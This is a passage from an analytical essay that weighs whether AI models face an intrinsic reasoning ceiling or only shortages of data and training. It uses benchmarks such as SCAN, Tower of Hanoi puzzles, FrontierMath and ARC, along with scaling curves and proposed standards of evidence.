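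Telling a model how to reason did not help much. In a preliminary study with 100 of the *MacGyver* problems, Qian and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1-mini to list the available objects, divide them into parts, work out the properties of each part and check every step. The solutions became less creative, and their feasibility rose from 3.44 to 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 5. Another language model gave these scores, so small differences may mean little.

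A shortage of knowledge about objects explains these failures at least as well as the limit Roli and colleagues argue for. Most text names objects and their ordinary uses but gives little detail about things like which edge of a key is rigid. A person learns such things by handling keys. If the models lack this knowledge, experience with real or simulated objects might supply it. The headline results also don't include a human score, and people often miss unusual uses too, as Duncker's candle problem shows.

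*CreativityBench* has a deeper limitation as a test of Roli and colleagues' claim, because Qian and colleagues built its tasks from uses already in their collection. A model that succeeds has found one of those uses, so its success can't show that programs find uses nobody has listed. A fairer test would give people and robots the same real objects and a new goal, let them try things out, and judge only whether they reached the goal.

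### Solving open problems

Open problems in mathematics have no published answers that a system could have learned. Roli and colleagues themselves use mathematics as an example of non-algorithmic insight. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, describing how he stumbled around a dark room until he found the light switch, then moved on to the next dark room. They say each move is neither a deduction nor a generalisation from examples.

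Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, compiled FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 maths problems with no known answers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. This result counts against the idea that a program can never solve a problem without a known answer, but it does not show that a program can do so reliably. Nor do the 66 failures establish a permanent limit, since a larger budget or a later model might solve more of the problems.

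Mathematics is also easier for programs than problems involving engine blocks and coconuts. Once mathematicians have fixed their axioms and rules of proof, a program can in principle work through every possible proof in order of length and eventually reach any that exists. The solution to an open problem may therefore be new to everyone and still belong to a set of possibilities defined in advance. Roli and colleagues can accept Astra's two solutions and still argue that the physical world has no such rules, but it is harder for them to argue that mathematical discovery needs something no algorithm has. They could object that Astra only combined known techniques, but many human proofs do that too.

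## What evidence would separate an intrinsic ceiling from a shortage of data or training?

GPT-6 Astra's 66 failures on open mathematical problems could come from an intrinsic limit or from a shortage of data or training, and researchers can't tell which from a single test. But the two explanations predict different results when researchers give a system more of something it might lack and test it again.

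### Rival predictions

Suppose N is the amount of some resource, such as the number of different environments a system trains in. Researchers often describe the error rate with a formula like

error = e + a × N^(−b)

Here a and b determine how fast the error falls, and e is the error floor, the error rate that would remain however large N became. If the system is only short of this resource, e should be zero, apart from mistakes in the test. If there is an intrinsic ceiling, e should stay well above zero whichever resource is increased, and even when all of them are increased together.

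| What researchers increase | What a shortage predicts | What a ceiling predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of training data | Fewer errors even on kinds of case still missing from training | Fewer errors only on the kinds they added |
| Computing power | Larger networks or longer reasoning keep reducing errors | Errors level off |
| Memory | The system stops failing once it can keep a full record | The same failures with the full record in view |
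| Tools | The system succeeds once a program does the calculation | The system still can't work out what to calculate |
| Training time | Errors on new cases keep falling | Errors fall on familiar cases but not on new ones |

If a system does not improve when given more of a resource, this shows only that it was not short of that resource. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on 125 interactive puzzles modelled on those that websites use to keep out bots. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved between 29.6% and 33.6% of them at every level of reasoning effort, while some other models improved with more effort. The stronger models concentrated their reasoning on the harder puzzles rather than reasoning for longer overall. Gemini's lack of improvement is therefore not evidence of a ceiling for learned systems in general.

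When a system has two shortages, fixing only one can also leave it failing most of the time. Suppose a robot finds the right tool 10% of the time and, once it has the tool, uses it correctly 10% of the time. It succeeds in 1% of attempts. Training that raises either skill to 90% increases its success rate to only 9%, but raising both to 90% increases it to 81%. Researchers who changed one thing at a time might conclude too early that the robot had reached an intrinsic limit.

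Even a well-established error floor doesn't show which kinds of system the limit applies to. To find out, researchers have to compare the system with others trained by a different method, with hand-written programs and with people.

### Two curves that separate late

Suppose the error rate follows one of two curves as the number of training environments grows.

| Training environments (N) | No floor: 0.60 × N^(−0.15) | Floor of 15%: 0.15 + 0.45 × N^(−0.214) |
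|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 100 | 30% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% | 17% |

With 100 environments, the curves are less than two percentage points apart. On a test of 500 cases, chance alone would typically shift the measured error by about two points, so the researchers could not tell which curve their results followed. They would also have to estimate a, b and e from the same few measurements, and error that falls slightly more slowly can look much like error that has reached a floor. Only much larger experiments would distinguish the two curves.

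Even when an error curve has no floor, reaching a low error can take an impractical number of environments. In the first column of errors, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as many environments. Going from 100 environments to about 10,000 cuts the error from 30% to 15%, but reaching 1% would take roughly 700 billion. This would be a shortage by definition, but someone deciding whether to use the system would find it hard to distinguish from a ceiling.

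A floor in such a curve applies only to the methods the researchers used to produce the environments and train the system. If one program generates all the environments, those after the first hundred may add little variety, and the error may level off for that reason. Environments from other sources could then lower the error. Mistakes in the test can also create a floor. If 15% of the test cases have no solution, even a perfect system will appear to have an error floor of 15%.

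### How a careful test can mislead

Researchers can look for the cause of a failure by changing a single feature of a task, as Singh and colleagues did when they made a folder read-only. But a change often affects more than the researcher intended. Adding pieces to a puzzle may require deeper planning, but it may also require a longer answer, create more chances for slips, or make the puzzle unsolvable.

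Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. When researchers train copies of the same network on different data, as Physical Intelligence did by varying the number of locations in its recordings from 3 to 104, the difference in results comes from the data. But the extra data may have improved the network's general ability, or may only have included something close to the test. To find out which, researchers have to keep whole kinds of cases out of the training data, and ideally have different people invent the kinds used for training and testing.

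Researchers also need to know that the test material was absent from training. Deleting exact copies isn't enough, because a network may have learned from a reworded or recoloured version of the same puzzle. Some researchers train a network from scratch on data they control, although a small network may not behave like a large one. Others generate random problems from a set so large that no training data could contain more than a tiny share of it, but these problems may have little in common with everyday ones. A private test avoids leaked answers, though developers can still prepare for its format.

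Comparisons with people are fair only if both receive the same information. A person who sees an ARC puzzle as a coloured picture has an advantage over a model that receives a grid of digits. Researchers can't match a training set to decades of human experience, but they can give people and systems the same instructions, notes and number of attempts. They can then compare how much each improves with the same hint, which depends less on their starting points.

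Finally, researchers can remove a limit on memory or output to see whether the failure disappears, but they must make sure that any tool they provide doesn't supply the answer. A calculator only does the sums the system chooses, whereas a program written for the test may contain the idea the system was supposed to find.

### Commands that networks could not recombine

The history of a test called SCAN shows how a failure can look intrinsic until someone changes the training. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced it in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). It pairs about 20,000 simple commands, such as "walk left twice", with the actions that carry them out. When the researchers withheld a random selection of commands from training, their networks got over 99% of them right.

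In a harder version, the networks learned "jump" on its own and learned to combine other verbs with words such as "twice". When tested on combinations like "jump twice", the best network succeeded about 1% of the time. The networks also did badly when a command required more actions than any command in training. These failures seemed to support a 1988 argument by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that neural networks lack people's systematic ability to recombine what they know.

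Five years later, Lake and Baroni largely removed this kind of failure. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer on many small tasks in which word meanings kept changing, so the network had to infer the meanings from a few examples and combine them. Its error on the "jump" test fell below 1%, but it still failed when it had to produce longer sequences than it had practised.

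Handling new lengths has remained harder for models than recombining familiar parts, but it also responds to changes in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) rewarded models for correct final outputs instead of training them to copy each piece of a reference answer. This helped most on tests of length, particularly when the new lengths were close to those in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that larger models and more data can produce success on unseen combinations if training covers enough of the possibilities, but that coverage alone is not always sufficient.

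Vishaal Udandarao, Ameya Prabhu and colleagues found a data shortage that is harder to fix in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in the data used to train models that connect pictures with text. For each fixed improvement on a concept, the models needed many times more examples of it. If, for example, each tenfold increase added ten percentage points, a model that recognised a rare bird 40% of the time after 100 pictures would need a million pictures to reach 80%.

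These results don't indicate a ceiling, because performance kept rising with the number of examples. They do suggest that collecting more of everything is an inefficient way to prepare for rare things. They also reveal little about entirely new things, because the trend is logarithmic and gives no prediction for zero examples. A system would have to recognise a new thing from a description or from its knowledge of similar things.

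### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* to have found a limit in models that reason at length before answering. They tested models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

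Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to reason less, although they had room to reason more. The models failed at about the same point even when the instructions included the complete solution method. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

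Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. His clearest objection was about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a three-person boat, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, but the test counted every failure on these cases against the models.

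He also argued that the tower puzzle tested whether a model would write out long lists. He asked several models for a short program that would print all 32,767 moves for 15 disks, and their accuracy was very high, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. By his own estimate of about ten tokens per move, the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, but they had failed well before that. He suggested that they could have continued but stopped early.

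In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with ten disks, the models typically made their first wrong move within about 100 moves, long before they ran out of space. Models had also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Removing randomness from DeepSeek-R1's word choice did not prevent the collapse either.

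Occasional slips can look like a collapse because one wrong move ruins the whole solution. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it solves a puzzle of T moves with probability pᵀ. At 99.9% per move, it would solve five disks 97% of the time, eight disks 77%, ten disks 36% and twelve disks 2%. But the Apple results don't fit a constant error rate. To go wrong within about 100 moves on ten disks, a model would need an error rate of around 1% per move. At that rate it would solve five disks 73% of the time, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

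Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, separated some of these explanations. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model no longer had to write a long answer, but it still started to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving back and forth without making progress.

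On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, the same model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, because few move sequences solve those puzzles. The number of moves was thus a poor measure of difficulty.

Shojaee and colleagues themselves suspect a shortage of data explains why models do worse on River Crossing than on the tower puzzle, since the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. The dispute thus leaves good evidence that these models lost track of long procedures, but much weaker evidence that no model trained this way could follow them.

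### Newer models, with and without tools

Letting models reason for longer has not solved the problem by itself. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that lost track of a puzzle's state and made illegal moves even when they were allowed to reason at length. Some of their longer answers just repeated themselves.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested whether the obstacle was finding a method or carrying it out. The task uses a randomly generated circuit, a list of conditions that each name three of twelve inputs and hold when all three are 1. Each condition also has its own switch, and the circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of the switched-on conditions hold. The model learns some of the conditions, sees 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and must name the three inputs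 in the next condition from 220 possible sets.

To solve it, the model has to calculate how the known conditions affect each example, cancel their effect and find the condition that explains what is left. The number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of known conditions, but the amount of calculation does. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Known conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol without tools | GPT-5.6 Sol with tools | Claude Opus 4.8 without tools | Claude Opus 4.8 with tools |
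|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

The only tool was the ability to write and run code. Four more of Sol's attempts with 255 conditions ended in server errors. An experiment with two small models suggests that success depended on running the code. After a successful step with 31 known conditions, the researchers left the working program visible but stopped the models from running it. On the next step, the models were right less than 1% of the time, even with three chances to revise their answers.

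Slips again explain much of the collapse. About half of the known conditions are switched on in each example, so 255 conditions require roughly 4,000 checks across the 32 examples, while 15 require about 240. If a model had to get every check right and had a 99.8% chance of getting each one right, it would succeed in 62% of cases with 15 known conditions, 2% with 127 and almost none with 255. These rates are close to what Opus 4.8 achieved without tools, though the match doesn't prove that slips caused its failures. A person without pen and paper would surely fail as well.

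Shojaee and colleagues object to tools because a student who uses software in a calculus exam has not shown that they understand calculus. But they accept that tools are valuable when no one has already written the program and the model must reason to develop it. Koplow's task is closer to that case than the tower puzzle, whose solution appears in many textbooks. A test of whether a whole system can cope with a new situation should allow the tools the system would normally have. Tests without tools measure only the network's own reasoning.

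### Reasoning outside the training distribution

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examines chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. The researchers trained networks from scratch so that they knew exactly what was new to the networks. The networks learned two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

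The networks saw three of the four possible two-step sequences of an alphabet operation and a position shift in training: the alphabet operation twice, and the two operations in either order. They scored 100% on these sequences. When tested on the fourth, two position shifts, they named the correct steps but gave the right answer only 0.01% of the time. Other networks, trained on the two operations in one order, gave correct answers for the opposite order, which produces the same result, but described the wrong steps.

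Zhao and colleagues concluded that such reasoning imitates patterns from training and breaks down outside them. They also prove an inequality, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the data grow

B is the largest possible loss on a case, and Δ measures how far the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The inequality puts an upper limit on the test error, but it doesn't show that the error must be high. When Δ is 1, the right side is at least 2B, so the inequality holds however well or badly the network does.

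Another of their experiments fits a shortage of data better than a ceiling. When they added a very small share of examples of the unseen kind, 0.015% of the data, the networks quickly learned to handle it. A sceptic can reply that each new kind of case would then need its own added examples, and an open-ended environment would never stop producing new kinds. The important test is whether more varied training helps networks handle kinds that are still missing from the data, so that fewer such additions are needed.

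A later experiment suggests that it can. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used a larger set of operations, including reversing a sequence and removing duplicates. The models saw one operation only in single-step examples and the others in combinations. They could still use that operation with high accuracy in sequences of nine steps, but only if they wrote out the steps. The two experiments differ in several ways, so the larger set of operations may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, they show that Zhao's result doesn't hold for every network that learns to reason in steps. But both experiments used artificial operations, and the later models had been trained on the operation by itself. When Zhao and colleagues left an operation out of training altogether, their networks never gave a fully correct answer for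 a sequence that used it.

### A small model with a suitable design

Data can also matter less than the learner's inductive bias. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC puzzles, with no text. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI 1 evaluation tasks, with two answers allowed per task. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one chip. Large language models had needed years of growth and a new way of reasoning to reach such scores.

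The network's designers built in a lot of knowledge about the puzzles. The network received the row and column of every cell and trained on copies of the puzzles that were rotated, reflected or recoloured. Simple rules discarded answers that did not match the examples, such as those of the wrong size. This kind of knowledge can contribute a lot to a model's score. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the researcher mvakde reports that a similar but weaker model's score fell to 24% without its knowledge of the grid's layout.

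The network had also trained on the worked examples from the evaluation tasks, though not on the answers it had to produce. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this "transductive" evaluation, meaning that the system learns from the tasks on which it will be tested. mvakde defends the practice by pointing out that everyone who takes the test receives those examples, but a person solves the tasks one at a time, whereas these models study all of them together before answering. When mvakde's model had to learn each task separately, its score fell to 20%.

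Training on the test tasks' examples can greatly improve a network's score. N8python reports in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* that a network with 50 million parameters rose from 9% to 47.75% when it trained on those examples and combined its answers to 128 altered versions of each puzzle.

The Cognizant model therefore shows that a learned system does not need enormous size or training on a large part of the internet to solve such puzzles. It is much weaker evidence that a system can handle what its makers did not foresee, because its makers designed it around this type of puzzle. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grids, a single model scored only about 17%. The public tasks are also a poor basis for comparing it with language models because, as mvakde points out, the answers are on the internet and may have been in those models' training data.

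### What each side should have to show

These cases suggest some standards for anyone who claims that learned systems face a ceiling:

- State which situations the claim covers, what level of performance it rules out, and whether it applies to any agent, any algorithm, learning from data or one recipe.
- Show that the test cases have solutions, and that people can find them with the same information.
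- Show that neither the answers nor close variants of them were in the training data.
- Remove limits on output, memory and tools, first separately and then together.
- Increase the variety of training over several powers of ten, and check whether a curve with a floor predicts the later results better than one without.
- Repeat the experiment with several training methods.
- Predict how systems that don't exist yet will perform.

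The 2018 SCAN paper did well on the first of these, because it described the failure precisely enough for its own researchers to overcome most of it later. *The Illusion of Thinking* initially failed the second, and its tests without tools did not meet the fourth. Zhao and colleagues met the third better than almost anyone, but their training had very little variety.

People who blame a shortage should also say which resource is missing, how much of it would be enough and roughly what that would cost. Otherwise they can answer every failure by asking for more data, and no result could count against their claim.

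Someone who believes in an intrinsic ceiling should abandon that view if a system matches people on many kinds of situation that outsiders invented after its training ended, provided its developers added nothing to prepare it. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is partial evidence of this, but developers had months to study the format. Someone who believes in a shortage of data or training should abandon that view, at least for the training methods tested, if error rates level off at a similar point with each method, even when the system has full memory and tools, while ordinary people solve the same cases. They should also doubt it if each new kind of situation needs its own training data and the variety in earlier training makes the next kind no easier to learn.

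The two sides could run such an experiment together. Many independent teams would invent kinds of task in secret, some for training and others only for testing, so that no single generator shaped both. The researchers would train systems on 10, 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 kinds, measuring the error on the test kinds each time. If the rival predictions were the two curves described earlier, they would put the error at 15% and 21% after training on 10,000 kinds. With 2,000 independent test cases, chance would typically shift the measured error by about one percentage point, so the researchers could tell which prediction was closer.
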